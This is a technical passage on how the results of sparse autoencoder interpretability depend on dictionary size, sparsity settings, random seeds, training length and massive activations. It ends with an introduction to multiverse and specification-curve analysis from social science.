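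Percentages have the same problem. If 500 features pass a test, they make up 3.1% of a dictionary of 16,384 features but only 1.5% of one twice as large. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* lists this as a possible reason why fewer features passed its tests in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, since the Llama dictionary was twice the size.

The share of features that two models have in common also depends on dictionary size. Ahmed and colleagues found that 59% of features matched between a model trained on brain scans of adults with tumours and one trained on scans of children with tumours. To tell how much of the remaining 41% reflects a difference between the patients, readers need to compare this figure with the overlap between two models trained on the same data, at the same dictionary size, with different seeds.

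### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. In the main version by Bussmann and colleagues, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the errors at all five sizes. If a general feature left out "Lily", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct "Lily" badly, because it couldn't use the Lily feature further down the list.

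On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | – | About 50% longer |

The loss of two percentage points in explained variance is small compared with the fall in absorption. In a separate comparison with 36,864 features, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder vectors and 55% in the BatchTopK ones, which suggests that fewer of the Matryoshka features were combinations. But on a chess model, where researchers know which board features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types with few active features and slightly worse with many.

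The innermost dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE is small, so its features tend to mix correlated concepts, a problem called hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. With each level weighted at about 0.75 times the next larger one, Matryoshka SAEs did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, though absorption and hedging both remained.

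Training a nested dictionary also doesn't replace testing at several sizes. The researcher still chooses the inner sizes and their weights, and all the levels come from one training run with one seed. A general feature that appears at every level is the same feature each time, so it counts as one observation rather than one per level. To show that the feature doesn't depend on those choices, the researcher would need to do a new run with different inner sizes.

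## Changing the sparsity setting

A claim such as "five features account for this behaviour" depends on how many features the SAE could use. With k = 20, a TopK SAE describes each token with at most 20 features, so five features are a quarter of the description. Five would be a much more striking result with k = 160. Dividing the count by L0 doesn't correct for this, because the sparsity setting also changes which features the SAE learns.

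### What a tighter limit changes

An L1 penalty lowers every activation by λ/2, so a feature turns off wherever its ideal activation is below λ/2. Suppose a feature's ideal activations on three tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 3. With λ = 0.6, it is active on the second and third tokens, at 0.2 and 2.7. Doubling λ leaves it active only on the third, at 2.4. The decoder vector is the same, but the feature now looks more selective, and someone labelling it from its active tokens might choose a narrower label.

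TopK has a similar effect because it keeps only the k strongest activations on each token. A feature that ranks 40th on some token is active there with k = 64 and inactive with k = 32, no matter how strong its activation is.

Training also adapts the decoder vectors to the limit on active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when this limit is too low, an SAE reconstructs its input better by blending concepts than by separating them.

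### Why too low an L0 mixes concepts

Their smallest example has two concepts, A and B, whose directions have length one and are at right angles. A appears alone on 40% of tokens, A and B appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. The SAE can use only one feature per token.

If its two features point exactly along A and B, it rebuilds A perfectly when A appears alone. When both appear, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

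If the first feature instead points along 0.6A + 0.4B, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when A appears alone, but falls from 1 to 0.08 when A and B appear together. The average error is 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.08, or about 0.15. Training therefore favours the mixed feature, although it matches neither concept.

This example keeps the second feature fixed on B. An SAE that could adjust both features would do even better by using one for A and the other for A + B. It would reconstruct every token perfectly using one feature at a time. A researcher could then truthfully report that a single feature accounts for each token, even though the network represents both A and B on half of the tokens where it represents either.

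Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same pressure exists with any number of concepts, as long as some inputs contain more of them than k allows. They also trained SAEs on artificial data with five concepts, two of them active on average. One concept was correlated with the other four. With L0 = 2, the SAE found all five. With L0 = 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even though it started there, and the features for the other four concepts each absorbed part of the correlated one. When the correlation was negative, they absorbed a negative amount of it, as if a feature for French poetry also contained a little "not Harry Potter".

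The proof doesn't explain the negative amounts because it assumes an SAE without bias terms, where blending in a positive amount always helps. The SAEs in the experiments had biases, which can supply the average contribution of any concept left out. Each feature would then only need to correct for concepts that appear with it more or less often than usual. This would also explain why uncorrelated concepts did not mix in the experiments.

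A larger test had 50 concepts, with 11 active on average. An SAE with L0 = 11 recovered them all. With L0 = 18, many features were still correct, but with L0 = 5 every feature was affected. The SAE with L0 = 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one with the correct dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and here that plot would have made the wrong dictionary look better.

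### Looking for a suitable L0

Nobody knows how many concepts are active at once in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for evidence of mixing in the dictionary. They compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder vectors in one SAE and average the absolute values. If two otherwise unrelated features each contain a component of 0.3 along the same third concept, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Widespread mixing therefore raises the average. In the 50-concept test, the average was lowest at the true L0.

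They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, the average similarity jumped once L0 fell below roughly 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few features also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

The agreement with the classifiers is useful evidence because the similarity was calculated without them, but it is indirect and comes from a few layers of two models. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so its lowest point gave little information about the best setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that one L0 can be too low for some features and too high for others, in which case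 no single value would be correct.

Song and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in artificial data with eight active concepts per sample. TopK SAEs recovered the concepts best with k = 8, and recovery fell faster below that value than above it. They suggest setting k to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess. However, their data was very unlike a language model's because it had only eight dimensions, so almost any eight directions could reconstruct a sample exactly.

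They also propose choosing k by training SAEs with several seeds at each value and picking the value where they agree most. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, agreement between their TopK SAEs was highest at k = 80, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's analysis of the same layer points to an L0 of 200 to 250. Mixed features could explain the difference, because SAEs trained on the same correlated data may learn the same mixtures whatever the seed. Features that recur across seeds at a low L0 are therefore not necessarily better separated.

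### The trade-off on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability at several sparsity levels on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in every SAE. As in their main experiment, they defined features as stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of new seeds and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. HierarchicalTopK is a variant that trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

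| SAE type | L0 or k | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
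| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

For TopK, increasing k from 32 to 80 adds four percentage points of explained variance and more than doubles the share of features that are unstable, raising their number from about 870 to 1,930.

At an L0 of about 63, ReLU has around 50 unstable features, compared with 1,600 for TopK, but it explains six percentage points less of the variance. Some of that gap may come from the L1 penalty shrinking the activations.

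Poorer reconstruction can't be the whole reason for ReLU's stability. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explains almost as much variance as a TopK SAE with k = 32, and its features are still far more stable, though it uses nearly three times as many active features per token.

The trade-off also varies with the type of SAE. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 but has about a third as many unstable features. The share of JumpReLU features that are unstable barely changes between L0 values of 58 and 93, so a higher L0 doesn't always make features less stable.

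### Is TopK or ReLU more stable?

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds for ReLU than for TopK, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their "standard" SAE is a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, so the findings seem to contradict each other directly. The experiments differ in several ways, though:

| | Song and colleagues, artificial data | Song and colleagues, language models | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
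|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of activations | 16 known concepts in 8 dimensions | Pythia-160M; Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Dictionary size | 16 | 16,384; 65,536 | 36 features per dimension | 16,384 |
| Training data | 50,000 samples | 500 million tokens | OpenWebText | 1 billion tokens |
| Sparsity | k set to the true value | Most consistent setting for each type | Similar for both types | L0 of 62 and 64 |
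| Measure | Average cosine with the true concepts | Average cosine between seeds | Share matched on encoder and decoder | Share found in at least 95% of seeds |
| TopK | 0.97 | 0.82; 0.79 | Lower | 52% |
| ReLU | 0.63 | 0.47; 0.57 | Higher | 81% |

The result on artificial data is weak evidence about real models. In eight dimensions, even random vectors would match the 16 concepts with an average absolute cosine of around 0.6, so the ReLU SAE's score of 0.63 means it learned almost nothing. This is possibly because the data gave concepts negative weights half the time, and a ReLU encoder can't produce negative values. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps negative values. If the one in the experiment did too, the test favoured TopK.

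The conflict on language models is harder to dismiss, because it isn't only due to how the teams measured stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62, 81% of features reappear at least 95% of the time, so at least 77% should have a match with a cosine above 0.7 in a typical new run. In Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE on Pythia, the average cosine is 0.47, so at most 68% of features could match that well. The two teams' ReLU SAEs therefore differed in stability, unless many of the GPT-2 features shared the same match.

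Dead and rare features probably account for some of this. Song and colleagues report more of them in their ReLU SAEs than in their TopK SAEs, and they include all features in their average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive dead features. But dead features are unlikely to explain the entire gap on Pythia. To do so, they would have to make up about half of the ReLU dictionary, assuming they matched at the chance level of about 0.15 and the rest matched as well as TopK features.

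On Pythia, TopK scored highest at k = 20, the lowest value in the search, and ReLU scored highest at the strongest penalty. Both might have scored higher with even fewer active features.

The difference in language models may also explain the disagreement. Both teams that found ReLU more stable compared the two types on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare both types of SAE on both GPT-2 and Pythia, treat dead features the same way, and calculate both measures on live features only. Until then, neither type can be called stable in general, and researchers should measure stability for the SAE they are using.

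### Testing a claim at several sparsity levels

To find out whether a claim depends on the sparsity setting:

1. Choose at least three levels for each dictionary size, such as half the original L0, the original and twice the original. If the original is well below 100, add a level near 200.
2. Train every SAE from scratch, with at least two seeds per level. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-concept test, an SAE that started with too low an L0 never fully recovered after they raised it, although one that started too high did.
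3. Measure L0, explained variance and the number of live features on the same new text.
4. Repeat the original test at every level, with the same pass rule and control features.
5. Compare SAEs of different types or sizes at matched L0, and again at matched explained variance.
6. State the range over which the claim holds and the first level at which it fails.

In step 5, two SAEs matched on L0 (the average number of features active per token) may still differ in explained variance, and two matched on explained variance may still differ greatly in L0. A conclusion that holds in both comparisons is much harder to attribute to the sparsity setting. If it holds in only one, the report should give both results.

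The best L0 can depend on dictionary size, which is another reason to test several levels. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 features for their 50 concepts, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. An L0 that suits a small dictionary may therefore be too low for a large one, and comparing the two at that L0 would confuse the effect of size with that of mixing.

### Reporting a sparsity result as a curve

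Suppose a team studies how a model chooses between "he" and "she". It replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's original preference remains. Then it keeps only the most important features and counts how many it needs. The results might look like this:

| L0 | Preference kept by the full SAE | Features needed for 90% of the full SAE's effect | Features needed for 50% of the original preference |
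|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 5 | 4 |
| 40 | 75% | 9 | 5 |
| 80 | 85% | 16 | 7 |
| 160 | 92% | 30 | 10 |

In the first row, five features account for 90% of the full SAE's effect. The full SAE keeps 60% of the model's preference at that setting, so the five features account for 54% of the preference. A paper that reported only this row would omit that the same 90% rule gives 30 features at an L0 of 160.

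The last column allows a fairer comparison because its target stays the same at every L0. The count still rises from 4 to 10, so part of the original result came from the sparsity setting. A plot of this column against L0 should show each seed as a separate line, along with the share of the preference that the same number of control features reproduces. Where the full SAE can't reach the target, the plot should mark that L0 as a failure rather than omit it.

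The team could then write: "With a dictionary of 16,384 features, fewer than ten features were enough to reproduce half of the preference at L0 values from 20 to 80, and ten were needed at an L0 of 160."

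## Finding out why a feature does not recur

When a feature fails to reappear under new seeds, it may have been an accident of one training run. But it may also describe something real that the other runs divided up differently, or that no run had trained long enough to settle. Each possible cause has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The match narrowly missed the threshold | Read off the best cosine in each new dictionary |
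| Training stopped too early | Plot the match rate against training tokens |
| Other seeds cover the same region with different features | Measure how much of their decoder vectors lies in the original group's subspace |
| A few very large activations dominate the SAE | Compare the decoder vector with the direction of greatest variance |
| The concept is rare, or always occurs with another | Count how often it appears, alone and with other concepts |
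| The dictionary has too many or too few features | Retrain at another size |

The first check is to look at the feature's best cosine in each run, which takes seconds. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known features. At a fixed cosine threshold, 55% of the known features switched between "recovered" and "missed" across three seeds, while the average best cosine changed by at most 0.0054. A feature with best cosines of 0.68, 0.69 and 0.71 has a similar counterpart in every run, even though it falls below a threshold of 0.7 in two of them. It still fails a pass rule that the team set in advance, but the report should give the cosines.

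### Training that stopped too early

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when an SAE has finished training. When Liu trained SAEs on the small arithmetic transformer, the error levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data). At that point, dictionaries from different seeds agreed no better than random ones, but their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Anyone who stopped training at epoch 20 would have concluded that almost no features recur.

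Too little training can also make a dictionary seem too large for stable features. This happened with some dictionary sizes on Pythia-410M. With enough training, all the sizes Liu tried reached about the same agreement relative to chance.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compared training runs with three seeds on Pythia-70M, separating features that matched in both of the other runs from features that matched in neither. With k = 64, features that matched in both made up 15% of the two groups combined after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. With k = 256, training on more tokens made little difference. By the end, only 21% of features were active often enough to analyse, and about 16% of those were stable.

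More training doesn't make every feature stable at lower k either. The best evidence is that Gerasimov and colleagues found about 8% of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Late in training, the share of stable features kept growing slowly while the unstable share stayed flat, so the gains came from features in between.

One way to check whether too little training is the cause is to save each seed's dictionary at several points, such as after a quarter, half and all of the training tokens, and plot the match rate. If the match rate is still rising at the end, a failure to recur is only weak evidence about the feature. If it has levelled off, the cause is probably something else. A claim about one feature also calls for a plot of that feature's own best cosine similarity, because the average can level off while a rare feature is still changing.

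### Different features for the same region

Suppose a layer represents the day of the week as a position on a circle. A dictionary with three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly, with at most two features active at once. So can a dictionary with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest vectors across the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

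Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2. They found the r directions that best summarise the decoder vectors of one seed's unstable features, then measured how much of the squared length of another seed's unstable vectors lies along those directions. It was nearly as much as lies along the other seed's own best r directions, so the unstable features of different seeds lie in much the same region.

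That region is large, though. The unstable vectors fill about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace of 460 dimensions would hold about 60% of the squared length of any set of vectors, so a high overlap means little unless r is small. The result shows that unstable features favour the same broad region in every seed, but not that a particular unstable feature belongs to a small group with a counterpart in another seed.

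The team also built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions to test whether a shared subspace could cause instability. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in a single plane, which the team called a rank-2 block. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every seed, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The learned versions of these 20 still overlapped across seeds more than expected by chance.

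However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain why the features don't recur. If a new seed placed 20 vectors at random in a plane, at least one would almost always fall within 46° of any given direction and count as a match. The learned vectors must have bunched together or picked up parts of other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say the model demonstrates one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real SAE arises this way.

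*Neighbor Crowding* found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur, contrary to its initial expectation that similar vectors would cause this kind of ambiguity. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature is active. Matched features had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation, which suggests that the matches were not just chance pairings among similar vectors. Six measurements from a single run, including crowding, together reached an AUROC of 0.87. They are a useful screen for teams that can't run more seeds, but the result excludes features that recurred in only some runs, which are the hardest to predict.

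### Concepts that fill a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts look more like the weekday circle than a single direction. They use "manifold" loosely to mean a curved shape with few dimensions inside the much larger activation space. They found such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved an activation step by step from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects behaviour.

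An SAE can represent a curve with a few features that together span the whole space containing it and all stay active along it, or with features that each cover one stretch of it. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama instead used many overlapping features, and no small group of them accounted for the whole curve. For calendar years, some features were active for years with the same last digit, while others responded to the decade.

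Many sets of tiles cover a curve equally well, so training with different seeds can produce different sets. This is a plausible explanation for seed dependence, but the main experiments compare SAE types and training settings, not seeds, so they don't show how much of the seed dependence is due to curves.

In a comparison of ways to group features for the same concept, decoder cosines failed but two other methods worked. One was a statistical model of which features are active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. The other was a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The comparison used only three concepts with three features each, so it is a reason to try these methods rather than proof that they work in general.

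A test for a shared subspace could go like this:

1. Build a group around the original feature from features that tend to be active with it, or that cover neighbouring values of the same concept.
2. Find the few directions that hold most of the squared length of the group's decoder vectors. Fix the rule for choosing their number, r, in advance.
3. Build a group in each new dictionary with the same rule, without looking at the directions from step 2.
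4. Project each unit-length decoder vector b in the new group onto those r directions, and average the squared length that remains:

   overlap = average of ‖Pb‖², where P is the projection.

5. Compare the overlap with that of control groups whose features are active about as often. Random vectors would give about r/d in d dimensions.

In the weekday example the overlap is 1, while random vectors in 768 dimensions would give 2/768, or 0.3%.

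If the group passes the recurrence test but the single feature fails, the claim has to be about the group. For example, "the model has a feature for Wednesday" could become "this layer represents the day of the week in a two-dimensional subspace that recurred in 9 of 10 new seeds, with different features covering it each time". Testing a causal claim then requires intervening on the whole subspace, because raising one feature may push the activation off the curve on which the days lie, to a point the network never produces.

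### A few very large activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models, the features the model depended on most were less likely to recur in another seed than randomly chosen ones. They ranked features by how much the next-token loss rose when they set each one to zero. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

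The cause was massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, mostly at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the affected models, they concentrate more than 90% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so it does not single out one of the many ways to reconstruct that direction.

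For example, suppose an SAE has to reconstruct 10v, where v is the PC1 direction. One feature along v can do it with an activation of 10. Two features with decoder vectors 0.6v + 0.8u and 0.6v − 0.8u, where u is any direction at right angles to v, can also do it with activations of about 8.3 each, because the u parts cancel. SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different u directions, so their features don't match. Removing one of the pair also leaves a large, uncancelled piece of u in the reconstruction, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside PC1, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

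A penalty on the size of the activations breaks the tie in favor of the single feature, which needs a total activation of 10, while the pair needs 16.7. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed L0 and reconstruction error outside PC1 by less than 1% each. For Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, the penalty raised the share from 11% to 98%. ReLU SAEs already have such a penalty, and at least 95% of their top 50 features had a match in every model.

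This problem affects about 1% of live features. Separating out PC1 left the match rate across whole dictionaries between 44% and 68%, so massive activations can't explain most seed dependence. Massive activations still matter because researchers often choose features to study from the top of an importance ranking.

The check uses two measurements. The first is the share of variance along PC1, which was 70% and 78% in the two Gemma 2 models, whose top features were highly reproducible, and at least 93% in the models with the problem. The second is the squared cosine between the feature's decoder vector and PC1. Delisle and Tan treat a value of 0.01 or more as a warning. Excluding such features from the ranking removed at most 4% of live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match. The warning does not apply to features that point almost entirely along PC1, since these recurred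 in every run.

Researchers who can retrain the SAE can instead subtract the PC1 part of the activations before the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the match rate of the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5% and lowered reconstruction error outside PC1 by up to 34%.

Explained variance needs the same correction. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, dividing the reported unexplained share by 1 − w gives the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1. One set of SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

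### When the data allow more than one dictionary

Even with ample training and no dominant direction, there may be no single correct dictionary. The mathematics of sparse dictionaries gives conditions under which there is one.

Suppose two different sets of at most k features rebuild the same activation exactly. Subtracting one sum from the other gives a combination of at most 2k decoder vectors that equals zero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that can be combined, with nonzero weights, to give zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two exact descriptions with at most k features each. Combining the two toy dictionaries that both rebuilt (3, 3, 4) gives a dictionary of four vectors that fails this condition, because its spark is at most 4 and k = 2 requires a spark greater than 4.

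*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody can check it for a large dictionary. A simpler condition also guarantees that a description with at most k active features is unique, but it requires every pair of decoder vectors to have an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For k = 64, that limit is 0.008. No set of 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions can meet it, because at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more. Descriptions may still be unique when the condition fails, but this test can't guarantee it.

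The spark condition concerns one fixed dictionary, but Song and colleagues' argument that different runs must learn the same dictionary relies on a uniqueness theorem that also assumes it. That theorem guarantees a single answer with a suitable set of k × C² samples, where C is the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. Their first artificial test had 16 features and k = 3, which gives 940,800 samples. The SAE did well with 50,000, so fewer samples are sometimes enough in practice. For 16,384 features and k = 20, the formula gives more than 10¹³⁰ samples.

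Real data also violate the theorem's other assumptions, since reconstruction is never exact and the number of active concepts varies between tokens. The dictionary is also unlikely to be exactly the right size. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for 80 known concepts. Its features matched the concepts with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. They attribute the gap to the spare features, which allow different runs to learn different good versions of the same concept. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the first figure covers only the best 80 features and the second covers all 160. With 80 features for 800 concepts, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

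When features are scarce, rare concepts get disproportionately few of them. In the same artificial data, the number of features for a group of concepts was proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common got about 25 times as many. A feature for a rare concept may therefore fail to recur because most runs had too few features to include it. Training a larger dictionary, or using training text with more examples of the concept, would test this explanation.

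Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about unique solutions. They prove that if an exact sparse dictionary exists and the inputs are varied enough, no exact dictionary of any size can use fewer features per input, and no different one of the same size can use equally few. A smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. Their theory also predicts that SAEs of increasing size recover the most common features first and keep them. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. This is good evidence that SAEs of different sizes share a core set of features, but not that the exact dictionary assumed by the theory exists. Even under the theory, no SAE can separate two concepts that always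 occur together in the training data.

### Designing an SAE with a unique solution

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to bring SAEs closer to the conditions for uniqueness. They first prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same inputs. This is another reason to compare activations directly, even if the decoder vectors match perfectly.

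Checking every combination of features is impossible, so the second theorem requires checking only the combinations the SAE uses. Two runs should learn nearly the same decoder vectors and activations if the features active on any two inputs are nearly at right angles, reconstruction is good and the data are varied.

They made three changes to a TopK SAE. The first lets activations be negative, so one feature can replace a pair with opposite directions. The second adds a penalty on overlap between features that the SAE might use together. The third gives the encoder several steps to choose the active features. On artificial data with 4,096 random concepts, the average cosine between runs rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999 with all three changes. The results on Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, were different:

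| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between runs | Overlap in active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also with the overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also with the multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The last column gives the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. A value of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active features agree, and 0.631 means that about 31 do. Allowing negative activations accounted for most of the gain in stability but slightly increased the error. The full version was almost perfect on artificial data, but on Pythia's activations it was less stable than plain TopK, although it had the best reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the right solution.

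### What other remedies gain and cost

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every decoder vector to be a weighted average of activations from the data. This keeps features away from directions the network never uses, and it made dictionaries for image models more stable. But the constraint also leaves the dictionary less freedom to reconstruct activations. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction when they tried the method on text activations.

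*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* uses ordered features. As in a Matryoshka SAE, successively longer prefixes of the feature list must each reconstruct the activation on their own. Fixing the order does not help by itself, because matching already ignores feature numbers. It helps only if the extra reconstruction requirements also rule out some of the competing dictionaries. HierarchicalTopK, which applies a similar idea to nested values of k, had far fewer unstable features than TopK on GPT-2 but explained slightly less variance.

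Pooling features from several runs avoids most of that loss. The pooled SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues built from recurring features scored slightly higher than a standard SAE on single-feature classification (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly lower on two tests that remove a concept by switching features off. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs, although a modest number was enough. Pooling also favours features that recur easily, so it may discard a rare feature that a researcher is looking for. Because the team selected features that recur, their presence in the pooled dictionary is not new evidence that they recur.

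*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler pooling method, averaging the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different starting weights. This reduces the random part of the error, but the result amounts to one large SAE that combines all the dictionaries and their active features, so it keeps unstable features without identifying them.

### Agreement that a method forces

A method that ignored the network and always returned the same list of vectors would get a perfect score for agreement between seeds. Less extreme methods can also inflate agreement. For example, if an Archetypal SAE could build its features from only a few data points, different seeds would almost have to produce similar features. Song and colleagues describe another method, mutual feature regularisation, which trains several SAEs at once and pushes their features towards each other. They object that it increases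 agreement without addressing why the features differ. Because these SAEs are not trained independently, a fair test would train two separate groups and compare features between the groups.

A gain in agreement is more convincing if a measure that the method didn't optimise also improves. On artificial data, features from different runs should move closer to the known concepts as well as to each other. On a real network, researchers can check activations on new text and the effects of interventions. They can also repeat the comparison on a network with random weights, where agreement should be low.

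In one such intervention, Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and changed their activations to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, but not when another noun did. With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the features aligned with PC1, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time. The more reproducible features were also more useful, but five of them were still far from enough to control the behaviour reliably.

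## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis as social scientists use them

Changing the seed, dictionary size and sparsity setting one at a time doesn't test combinations, and a claim that holds under each change alone may fail when two are made at once. Social scientists have a similar problem, because one data set can support dozens of defensible analyses but a paper usually reports only one or a few. Since the mid-2010s, they have developed ways to run many combinations of analysis choices and report all the results.

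### Many defensible analyses, one reported result

Before testing anything, a researcher has to decide which observations to exclude, how to combine questionnaire items and which other variables to adjust for. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn called the freedom to make these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Someone who tries several combinations of choices and publishes only the one that gives a statistically significant result can find an effect in almost any data.

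Gelman and Loken argued in a 2013 essay that the problem, which they called the garden of forking paths, can arise even if the researcher runs only one test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If the researcher instead looks at the data and then runs the more promising of two independent tests, the chance of a false positive can be as high as 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

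For example, Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013) studied whether women's religious and political attitudes change with fertility over the menstrual cycle, and whether the change differs between single women and women in relationships. One answer option for relationship status was "dating or involved with only one partner". They counted women who gave this answer as single, but counting them as in a relationship would be just as reasonable.

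Steegen et al. (2016) analyzed the data both ways. For social political attitudes, the result was significant in at least 65 of 70 versions of the data when they counted these women as single, and in none of 70 when they counted them as being in a relationship.

### Running every combination

A multiverse analysis, the method that Steegen et al. introduced with this example, has five steps:

1. List the choices needed to turn the raw data into a result.
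2. Write down the reasonable options for each choice.
3. Combine the options in every possible way, and drop combinations that contradict themselves.
4. Run the same test on every combination.
5. Show all the results, arranged so that readers can see which choices change them.

They varied five choices in processing the fertility data. They used five ways to define high and low fertility, three ways to classify relationship status, three rules for excluding women with irregular cycles, and two rules for excluding women who were unsure of their dates. They also estimated the start of a woman's next period in two ways for the first study and three for the second. Where possible, they took the options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, so those researchers would have little reason to call them unreasonable.

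For the first study, this gave 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent because they used a woman's reported cycle length for one step and her calculated cycle length for another. Removing them left 120, and the same procedure left 210 for the second study.

| Outcome | Original result | Significant combinations |
|---|---|---|
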